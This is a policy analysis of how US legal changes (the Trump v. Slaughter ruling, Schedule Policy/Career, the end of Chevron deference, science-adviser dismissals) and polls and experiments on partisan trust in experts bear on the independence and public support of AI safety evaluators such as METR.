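Congress put many US regulators under boards whose members a president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect.

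One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them.

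The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now unlikely to survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the main exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already dismissed dozens of protected officials before the ruling, including Democratic members of agencies that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products. A president can therefore use one legal theory to remove the leaders of many agencies at once, a common-cause failure through the control channel.

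This matters for AI even though no federal AI regulator exists. The FTC enforces some of the existing laws that opponents of new AI rules want to rely on, and the president can now fire its commissioners at will.

The majority did say that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. An AI testing institute that answered to Congress and only published findings might therefore stay independent of the president, but it could not punish a developer that refused to hand over a model.

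### Reclassifying career officials

Career officials work below the agency heads, and the law has long protected them from being fired for political reasons. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a job category that would have made career staff who influence policy easier to fire. Biden abolished it in 2021. Trump brought it back on his first day in office in 2025, and it is now called Schedule Policy/Career.

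The government's personnel office, OPM, issued the final rule in February 2026. It noted the president's view that "policy resistance" by officials was a significant problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. Agencies had suggested about 50,000 positions, or 2% of the federal workforce.

On June 3 Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the new category. That is far fewer than 50,000, but about twice the number of posts that presidents could already fill themselves, which Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026) puts at roughly 4,000. The employees can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent panel (McKenzie, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, 2026). Bans on political discrimination and on retaliation against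 whistleblowers still apply, but OPM (2026) has left each agency to police its own compliance.

In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), Bednar, a law professor who opposes the policy, reviewed the 229-page list of positions and found that most of the job titles concerned management, budgets, personnel and legal work. The list also included epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the CDC. The Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing centre, was among the five departments with the most positions on the list, but that doesn't mean any AI testers were on it.

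Bednar suspects that the government started with senior managers because including them is easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. Unions and advocacy groups have sued. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exception to cover political appointees, not career staff. The category remains in force while the cases continue.

Trump has also claimed a constitutional right to fire career officials without using the new category. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a case on such firings (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October a New York judge, Jesse Furman, rejected the claim that civil service law takes away the president's power. In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s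 Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the government wins these cases, it will have little need for the new category.

### The end of deference to agencies

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to end Chevron deference, a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress may still explicitly give an agency discretion. The decision is still good law, and the majority in *Slaughter* quoted it.

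Suppose Congress required tests for AI models that pose a "catastrophic risk" but did not define the term. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted a reasonable definition from the agency's experts. Now a judge would decide which definition best fits the law, although the experts' findings about what a model can do would still carry weight. The 2024 ruling therefore weakened expert authority across the federal government, regardless of what the public thought of any agency.

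*Loper Bright* also limits the president. If a president takes control of an agency and tells it to reinterpret an old law, courts no longer have to accept the new reading. The ruling could weaken the government's case in the lawsuits over career officials, which depend partly on what Congress meant by "policy-determining" work. Unlike the other two changes, this one moves power from experts to judges without giving politicians more of it.

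### Science advisers and the EPA's research office

Federal agencies recruit outside scientists to advise them, mostly as volunteers. The government has dismissed hundreds of these advisers since Trump returned to office, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). In February 2025 Trump ordered the closure of several advisory committees, including one on long COVID, and said he wanted a smaller government that was more accountable to the public.

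In 2019, during his first term, President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the advisory committees that no law required. A quota like this can close many committees without anyone attacking the scientists on them, but it leaves in place those that Congress established by law.

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff and studied the health effects of pollution. The closure was part of wider cuts that reduced the agency's workforce from about 16,000 to about 12,400. The EPA said the cuts would save nearly $750 million, and its head, Lee Zeldin, presented them as responsible use of taxpayers' money. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the replacement for the research office is a unit within the administrator's own office.

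A smaller budget would explain a smaller research office, but not why the remaining scientists should move to the office of the politician who decides the rules. The plan to have senior AI testers report to the White House raises the same question.

According to Government Executive, the trade publication that carried Graham's report, federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 staff between September 2024 and February 2026. The period starts before Trump took office, and the total doesn't separate dismissals from resignations and retirements. Still, the figure suggests that much of the expertise would be gone even if a later government restored every legal protection.

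### The democratic case for political control

One argument for letting presidents fire regulators is that voters don't elect regulators and can't remove them. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that when one president is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that protecting agencies from the president doesn't take them out of politics, since it often makes them depend more on Congress. Trump made a similar argument about career staff in the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, calling the power to remove them "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". He cited surveys in which only a quarter of federal supervisors believed they could remove a serious underperformer.

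Experts can also be biased, or captured by the industries they regulate. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, gave the example of William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former Republican congressman who seems to have got the job through party loyalty and perhaps through his ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch also pointed out that policy nearly always involves choices between values, which technical knowledge can't settle. Deciding how much AI risk to accept in return for faster progress is one such choice.

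These arguments are serious, and some evidence supports them. Bellodi and colleagues cite research finding that populists often delivered what they had promised, so voters who wanted those policies got them. Independent experts might have blocked or delayed some of the policies.

There is less evidence that political control leads to better government. Italian towns with populist mayors went over budget on more contracts and repaid less debt. In a cross-country study cited by Bellodi and colleagues, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch estimated that income per person under populist leaders ended up more than 10% below what it would most plausibly have been without them. That estimate depends on choosing the right comparison countries, so it is weaker evidence than the Italian results.

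The Trump administration has not used its powers mainly against poor performers either. It cited its priorities as the reason for firing the FTC commissioners. It also asked job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it, until a judge blocked the question in September 2026, according to AFGE (2026), the federal employees' union that brought the case. Dismissing people who disagree with a policy is consistent with Roberts's argument, but it does little to remove incompetent staff.

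Accountability also requires voters to see what the government has done. If a president controls AI testing but keeps the results secret, nobody can check how the president has handled that responsibility. The democratic argument therefore supports political control of AI testers only if the government publishes enough for outsiders to judge the results.

The argument is weakest for scientific advisers who have no legal power, because an elected official who dislikes their advice can ignore it. Dismissing them mainly deprives the public of a second opinion. The vaccine committee's votes, however, had legal force, so it was reasonable to want someone answerable to voters to help choose its members.

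Gorsuch worried about the result of the ruling he joined. Congress gave these agencies wide powers partly because it believed they would be independent, and a president can now combine those powers. One agency might investigate a company that fell out of favour, another might impose a new rule on it, and a third might prosecute it. An AI developer in that position would have good reason to tell the government what it wanted to hear about a safety test.

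### Law, appointments and public distrust

Legal powers explain these failures much better than public distrust does. Trump attacked the Federal Reserve far more loudly than the FTC, yet Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Fed while the FTC commissioners lost theirs. The courts treated the two bodies differently because of their functions and history, not their popularity. In Italy, too, the turnover occurred among officials whom mayors had the power to move.

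There is also little sign that the public asked for these changes. Bednar reports that 94% of the more than 40,000 comments on the rule for career staff opposed it. People who comment on federal rules are not typical voters, and many belong to groups that organise such responses. Still, a government responding to widespread anger at officials might have expected more support.

The courts have limited what presidents can do, though slowly and unevenly. AFGE's list of its lawsuits includes a September 2026 ruling against a plan to cut the federal disaster agency's staff by about half. It also includes defeats, such as the dismissal of the union's challenge to the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency. That dismissal is on appeal. Congress had written protections for the disaster agency into law, which gave it a stronger position than the AI testing centre would have.

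Distrust may matter more at an earlier stage, when voters choose a government. Bellodi and colleagues think that voters turn to populists after losing faith in politicians and established parties. If so, distrust helps decide who gets the power to dismiss experts. But their study did not measure trust, and their theory is about distrust of political elites, so voters may not have distrusted the experts who later lost their jobs.

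In these cases, governments therefore did nearly all the direct damage through laws and appointments, though distrust probably helped them win office. AI testers could keep the public's confidence and still lose their jobs after an election fought over immigration or prices. A better reputation would protect them only if it made politicians unwilling to remove them or led a legislature to protect them by law.

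## What surveys show about trust in experts and support for AI rules

Officials with legal powers did most of the damage in the American and Italian cases, but an attack on one group of AI experts could still harm the others through public opinion. That depends on whether people judge experts as a whole or each group separately. It also depends on whether people still want AI rules after they stop trusting the people who wrote them.

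### One kind of trust or many

The largest survey of trust in scientists, published by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues in 2025, covered 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most scientists were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. In September 2026, critics of the evaluator METR mostly attacked its independence and honesty, and people trust scientists less on those qualities than on competence.

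In the United States, trust in scientists also differs by party. In October 2024, Pew found that 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Overall confidence was 76%, down from 87% early in the pandemic. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania found in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that views of AI scientists differed less by party.

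People who trust one institution tend to trust others. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults and found a correlation of 0.68 between trust in governments and trust in AI companies, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is surprisingly high, given that governments are supposed to regulate AI companies. Some of the correlation may arise because people who give one institution a high score give the next one a high score out of habit.

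International evidence points more towards people holding separate opinions of different institutions. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional data on 40,960 people from 24 national samples of the World Values Survey. Optimism about science and technology was among the best predictors of a favourable view of AI in every sample, but the kinds of trust that mattered varied from country to country. The paper argues that trust in regulators, scientific experts, technology companies and the news media is not interchangeable. Someone who thinks the government is corrupt may even like AI more, as a replacement for officials.

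Trust in experts therefore seems to have a shared part and a part specific to each group of experts. But these surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether a loss of trust in one group spreads to the others. The vaccine scares are better evidence of that, and the size of the spillover in those cases varied a great deal.

### Why a small shared part matters

Suppose 60% of the public trusts each of three expert bodies, and politicians will defend a body as long as most people trust it. Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the public loses some trust in experts in general, which lowers trust in all three bodies by six percentage points. Each body also has a one-in-ten chance of a scandal of its own, which lowers trust in only that body by six points.

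1. A body loses its majority only if both things happen, which leaves it at 48%. The chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.
2. If nothing were shared, and each body faced both risks separately, the chance of all three losing their majorities would be 0.01^3, or one in a million.
3. Because the general souring hits all three at once, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1^3, or one in 10,000.

The shared part makes joint failure 100 times more likely, although it can't bring down any of the three bodies by itself. It leaves trust in all three at 54%, where a scandal they would normally survive is enough to bring them down. A poll taken at that point would still show that most people trust each body, so anyone relying on it could easily miss the danger.

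### Whom Americans trust to set AI rules

Americans seem to trust independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards, according to a survey cited in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). Democrats and independents in that survey were especially doubtful of the federal government, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If he is right, distrust of government regulators could shift to Republicans after a Democratic win.

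The alternatives have weak support:

- **The government.** In a survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none. Fox News polls found 39% confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in 2023 and 36% in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
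- **AI companies.** Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the companies' leaders in the poll behind Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. Another 74% had little or none.
- **The political parties.** In late September, 39% of adults thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports.

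If a campaign discredited independent experts, the public would have no obvious group to trust instead. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. METR and the other evaluators would like to benefit from that support, but some of it may come from the appeal of the word "independent", and their critics deny that they are independent.

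Most people have probably never heard of these evaluators. In early October, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Amodei had been in the news all September, and METR is surely less well known. Few people therefore had an opinion of METR that an attack could change, and few were ready to defend it.

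Americans are also more likely to want the federal government to lead on AI regulation than the states, which have passed most of the country's AI safety laws. In an early 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and the rest were unsure. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are well protected legally, but a national law that overrode them might not upset many voters if it looked strong enough.

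### What a general loss of trust might do to support

A simple theory would be that people support AI rules because they trust whoever writes them, so support should fall when trust does. Bullock and colleagues tested part of this theory. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, then estimated how much each kind of trust predicted that support when the other kinds stayed the same. Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

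| One standard deviation more trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |

Trust in government goes with support for rules, as the theory predicts. But people who have more of one of the three kinds of trust tend to have more of the others, so a general loss of trust would probably reduce all three. If each fell by one standard deviation, these figures imply that support for slowing AI would rise by 0.41 (−0.23 + 0.27 + 0.37), and support for bans by 0.30. Lower trust in the regulators would reduce support, but lower trust in what they are supposed to control would increase it by more.

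The increase is smaller after controlling for how dangerous people think AI is. Support for slowing AI then rises by 0.16, and support for bans hardly changes. But distrust plausibly also makes AI look more dangerous, and if so, the larger figures are the better estimate of its effect.

Perceived danger was the strongest predictor. When it was one standard deviation lower, support for slowing AI was 0.49 lower and support for bans was 0.59 lower. Calling the danger a hoax might therefore weaken support for rules more than attacking the regulators would. These are correlations from a single 2023 survey, so they don't prove that changing one attitude would change another. The survey also measured trust in governments and companies, not independent experts. Its measure of trust in government was partly based on whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI, which isn't quite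 the same as trusting them.

### Polls before and after the "hoax" posts

Ideally, a pollster would have asked the same people about AI rules just before and just after September 14, when President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and published the answers by party. No available poll does this, but some come close enough to be useful.

Before September, the parties were not moving apart on regulation. The Annenberg centre asked mostly the same people in the spring and again in the summer whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who thought so rose slightly in both parties, and the gap between them went from 24 points to 22.

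Other polls from before the posts found smaller gaps. In March, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats. In mid-2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Majorities of both parties supported it, according to Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

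The earlier polls on the speed of AI development include a May survey from YouGov (2026) and a July one in YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*.

Two polls came after the posts. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with margins of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters ended on October 5. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, gives the Reuters/Ipsos results by party.

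| When | Pollster | Share who think | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| July | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| Late September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| February–March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government does too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
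| March | Vanderbilt | AI should be regulated | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Mid-2026 | AI Policy Institute | Government should review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Early October | Reuters/Ipsos | Regulation should be stricter | 80% | 61% | 19 |

The party gap on speed looks wider after the posts. The May poll is the better comparison with AP-NORC's because almost nobody was undecided in either, whereas about one in ten people in the July poll had no opinion. Between May and late September, the Democratic figure hardly changed, but the Republican figure fell by 14 points. A partisan cue from Trump would produce this pattern, but so might the change of pollster, and Republicans could have changed their minds at any time in those four months.

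On regulation, the gap before September ranged from minus 5 to 24 points depending on the question, so the 19-point gap in October is not very informative. Republican support for regulation is more informative. It ranged from 53% to 64% in the earlier polls and was 61% after the posts, so there is no sign that it collapsed.

Navigator, a progressive polling group, used the same wording in September and again from October 1 to 5 to ask whether people had a favourable view of AI. Among Republicans, 47% were favourable and 48% unfavourable in September, compared with 54% and 39% in October. Net favourability rose 16 points among Republicans and 10 points among all Americans. If Republicans were between 30% and 40% of the sample, it rose six or seven points among everyone else, so the gap between Republicans and the rest widened by nine or ten points.

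Trump's posts may not be the reason. Republicans had been just as favourable towards AI in December 2025, so the warnings in September may have frightened some of them, who then calmed down. Navigator's September interviews may also have overlapped with the posts. A person can also like AI and still want rules for it, as most people do with cars.

Quinnipiac's polls allow a clearer comparison of opinion before and after the posts because they repeated the same question. In late September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac's announcement did not break this result down by party, so opposite shifts among different parties' supporters could have cancelled out.

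Democrats and Republicans do differ in how serious they think AI's risks are. In a September 18–21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Republicans may already have been less worried in July, when University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about 85% of each party saw AI as risky for society. That figure would not have shown the difference because it included people who thought AI only somewhat risky.

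The party gap therefore widened on how people feel about AI, and probably on whether AI is moving too fast, but there is no good evidence that it widened on whether to regulate AI.

### Wanting the rules but not trusting the rule-makers

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important priority for the government, and the shares of Democrats and Republicans were similar. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

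Many Republican voters did not adopt Trump's view. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, right after the posts. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation and 18% put innovation first. While 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. Three weeks later, a third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough.

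Data centres are another issue on which Republicans have disagreed with a president they generally support. Trump has promoted their construction, yet in the Annenberg surveys Republican opposition to new ones nearby rose from 39% in early 2026 to 54% in the summer. People can see a data centre from the road and may blame it for their electricity bill, so they need a politician's opinion less than they would when judging a safety test.

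Much of the public support for AI rules may come from distrust of companies rather than trust in experts. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four people thought technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Someone who thinks this can want strict rules without having a high opinion of METR, Congress or the president. Support for AI rules could therefore survive a scandal that ruined the reputation of AI evaluators.

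However, it is easy to support a general goal. Almost anyone would say that AI should stay under human control, including people who disagree about who should control it. The pollsters also didn't ask whether people would accept a decision they disliked. A voter who supports independent standards might feel differently if an evaluator's report delayed a product they wanted or led to job losses at a nearby company.

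Even if public support for AI rules survives a loss of trust in experts, it might not protect the existing rules. If voters want regulation but think the current experts are dishonest, a politician could please them by replacing those experts with loyal ones. The public might not notice that this had weakened the rules.

### China, low salience and the gap between opinion and law

Support looks weaker when a question mentions the rules' possible downsides. A Politico poll published on September 16 found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to prioritize competing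 with China.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent standards in response to a question that mentioned slower development but not China. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. An opponent of AI rules may therefore persuade more people by talking about China than by calling the experts liars. That argument could weaken several measures at once, even if the public still trusted the people behind them.

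AI is also a low priority for most voters. When Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August about the country's most important problem, 22% chose the economy and jobs. AI was not on the list of answers, and only 7% chose "other". The poll came before the September warnings, so it may understate how much people care about AI now. But even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be.

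Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead on who would handle AI better. Navigator gave Democrats a nine-point lead in October, but 44% trusted neither party or didn't know, compared with 20% on immigration. With opinions this unsettled, AI rules may still win support from both parties, and a party leader could also sway the many voters who have no fixed position.

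Majorities in both parties support stricter AI regulation, but Congress has not passed a federal law, and in early October it still seemed unlikely to act before the midterm elections on November 3. Voters who care more about prices or immigration rarely punish a legislator for inaction on AI.

The same gap between public opinion and law gives existing measures some protection. If majorities can want a law for years without getting it, a fall in public trust need not lead to a quick repeal either. The Federal Reserve's long survival amid partisan distrust also suggests this. The delay gives much less protection to bodies that an official can close or silence without a vote, because most voters would have to notice the closure and care enough to punish the official for it.

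## What experiments show about party signals and trust in scientists

Republicans seem to have become less worried about the speed of AI development around the time of President Trump's "hoax" posts, but polls can't show whether the posts were the reason. Leaders often repeat what their supporters already think, and both may be reacting to the same news. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read either a political message or something else. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything but the message, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

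Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Republicans have since become more favourable and Democrats less so, according to a poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the Greens and the Democrats were the keenest on moderating what AI systems produce, which matched their party leaders' statements. The leaders may have persuaded their voters or adopted a position their voters already held, and an experiment is needed to test which.

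### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 US adults read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

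Among Trump supporters, reading about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered the belief that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and the belief that it was unbiased by 0.63. These are large effects. The first is more than twice the gap between the two groups without the message, when Trump supporters rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

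Seeing the endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose an article from *Nature*. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't.

Some of the distrust spread to other scientists. Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general fell by 0.13 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.16 on bias, which is 15% and 25% of the fall in their trust in *Nature*. Their belief in human-caused climate change did not change significantly. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature"*. They confirmed the damage to the journal but found weaker evidence that it had spread to other scientists. Zhang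 also warns that the spread may depend on *Nature*'s fame, because people may see the journal as representing science as a whole. Few people would see METR that way, so distrust of it may spread less.

The endorsement damaged *Nature* two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. People who already considered the journal political learned less from the endorsement. An AI evaluator that most people have never heard of, or assume to be neutral, could therefore lose a lot of trust the first time they see a believable reason to think it partisan.

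### Scientists who post about politics

Endorsements by journals are rare, but many scientists discuss politics online. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) found that 44% of nearly 98,000 US academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five contested issues, including abortion and immigration, between 2016 and 2022, compared with only 7% of other American users.

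To measure the cost, they asked 1,704 Americans to rate the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. Each profile had a randomly chosen field, gender, seniority and university, along with a Twitter biography and a real tweet that showed the scientist's politics. The table compares each type of scientist with a politically neutral one:

| Scientist's politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
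|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% less credible | About the same | 26% less credible |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% less | About the same | 16% less |
| Moderate Republican | 9% less | 18% less | 3% more |
| Strong Republican | 39% less | 60% less | 12% less |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results. The largest penalty came from Democrats, so hostility to experts from the other side isn't limited to Trump's supporters. The gap between 39% and 11% is less reliable, because each political type was represented by only one biography and one tweet, and the strong Republican's may simply have been more off-putting.

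Scientists can also lose credibility without mentioning a party. In another test with invented economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that sharing research on a politically charged topic was enough to put off people whose politics it didn't suit. If AI risk became a party issue, evaluators who avoided politics might still lose the trust of one party's supporters whenever they published a worrying result.

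### Advocacy that did little harm

Some public stands may not reduce trust in scientists. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans short accounts of a protest against oil and gas drilling. Participants found a scientist who joined the protest no less credible than one who only endorsed it, and their trust in environmental science was no lower. But the study didn't include a scientist who did neither, so both joining and endorsing could have reduced credibility or trust.

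Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, added that comparison. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about a climate scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who explained research to the public. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, but agreed with both scientists about equally. In the second, 636 people read about a scientist arrested for blocking trains and one who only taught and did research. The arrest lowered ratings of the scientist's expertise by 0.63 standard deviations and trust in others working on the same subject by 0.25.

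An earlier experiment, published by John Kotcher and colleagues in 2017, found that climate scientists who argued for a policy in a news interview lost little credibility, except when the policy was building nuclear power plants. Together, these studies suggest that scientists lose more credibility for protesting than for giving policy advice, and the most for breaking the law or backing a candidate. An AI researcher who supports a testing law probably risks much less credibility than one who campaigns for a party.

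Distrust also seems to have spread further in the arrest experiment than in Zhang's:

| What people read | Fall in trust in the source | Fall in trust in others | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s endorsement (knowledge) | 0.85 | 0.13, US scientists | 15% |
| *Nature*'s endorsement (bias) | 0.63 | 0.16, US scientists | 25% |
| A scientist's arrest (expertise) | 0.63 | 0.25, scientists on the same subject | 40% |

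This may be because people extend distrust more readily to close colleagues than to scientists in general. The comparison is rough because Zhang's figures cover only Trump supporters, and because everyone in the arrest experiment saw both scientists, which may have increased the contrast.

If the same shares held for AI, an attack that lowered Republicans' trust in METR by 30 percentage points might lower their trust in other evaluators by 5 to 12 points. If Republicans are a third of the public and nobody else reacts, public trust in those evaluators would fall by only 1.5 to 4 points. However, a legislator who depends on Republican voters would face the larger drop.

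### The same evidence under Trump and Biden

People may also distrust experts because of who is in charge of them. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, tested this with a rule that let farmers spray antibiotics on citrus trees to fight a disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the rule with the same scientific evidence under both Trump and Biden, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that Trump's EPA considered the spraying safe and others that Biden's EPA did.

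All 5,566 participants were Democrats. Support for keeping the spraying legal was 28.6% among those who read about Biden's EPA and 21.1% among those who read about Trump's. Those who read about Trump's EPA also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less, and gave 39% of a $1 bonus to a group that opposed the spraying, compared with 34% among those who read about Biden's.

Three days later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, both groups were willing to pay about the same for an $8 orange juice voucher ($1.69 under Trump and $1.61 under Biden). Either the effect had faded or people's distrust of the agency was too weak to change what they would pay.

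This experiment suggests that the White House's plan to directly supervise senior staff from the US AI testing centre may have lowered Democrats' trust in the centre's results, even if the tests stayed the same. Similar supervision under a Democratic president would presumably lower Republicans' trust, but the experiment didn't include any Republicans.

### Cues from party leaders

Partisan cues can also change support for a policy when no scientist is involved. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a US free trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. People liked the agreement less when their own party opposed it or the other party backed it.

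Party cues can also determine whether a correction works. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), false claims about a new vaccine made Democrats and Republicans similarly worried about it. A correction reduced the worry only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party. False accusations against AI evaluators may work the same way. A Republican such as Senator Budd, who called the testing centre's experts a trusted resource, could probably reassure Republicans better than the evaluators could.

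Both experiments were about something people had no settled opinion on, a hypothetical agreement or an unfamiliar vaccine, so they probably show party cues at their strongest. They can't show how much a leader would change the minds of people who had already decided.

### The few experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied a party leader's position on AI safety rules. The closest is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which had 11,418 participants in total. In late 2024, the researchers showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy political statements about AI and automation. The statements were about jobs and the economy, not safety, and carried no party label.

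In the group that read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who began with a positive view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with a negative view reacted more to the optimistic one, so the statements brought their opinions closer together. Adding a party label to the statements might well have pushed their opinions further apart instead.

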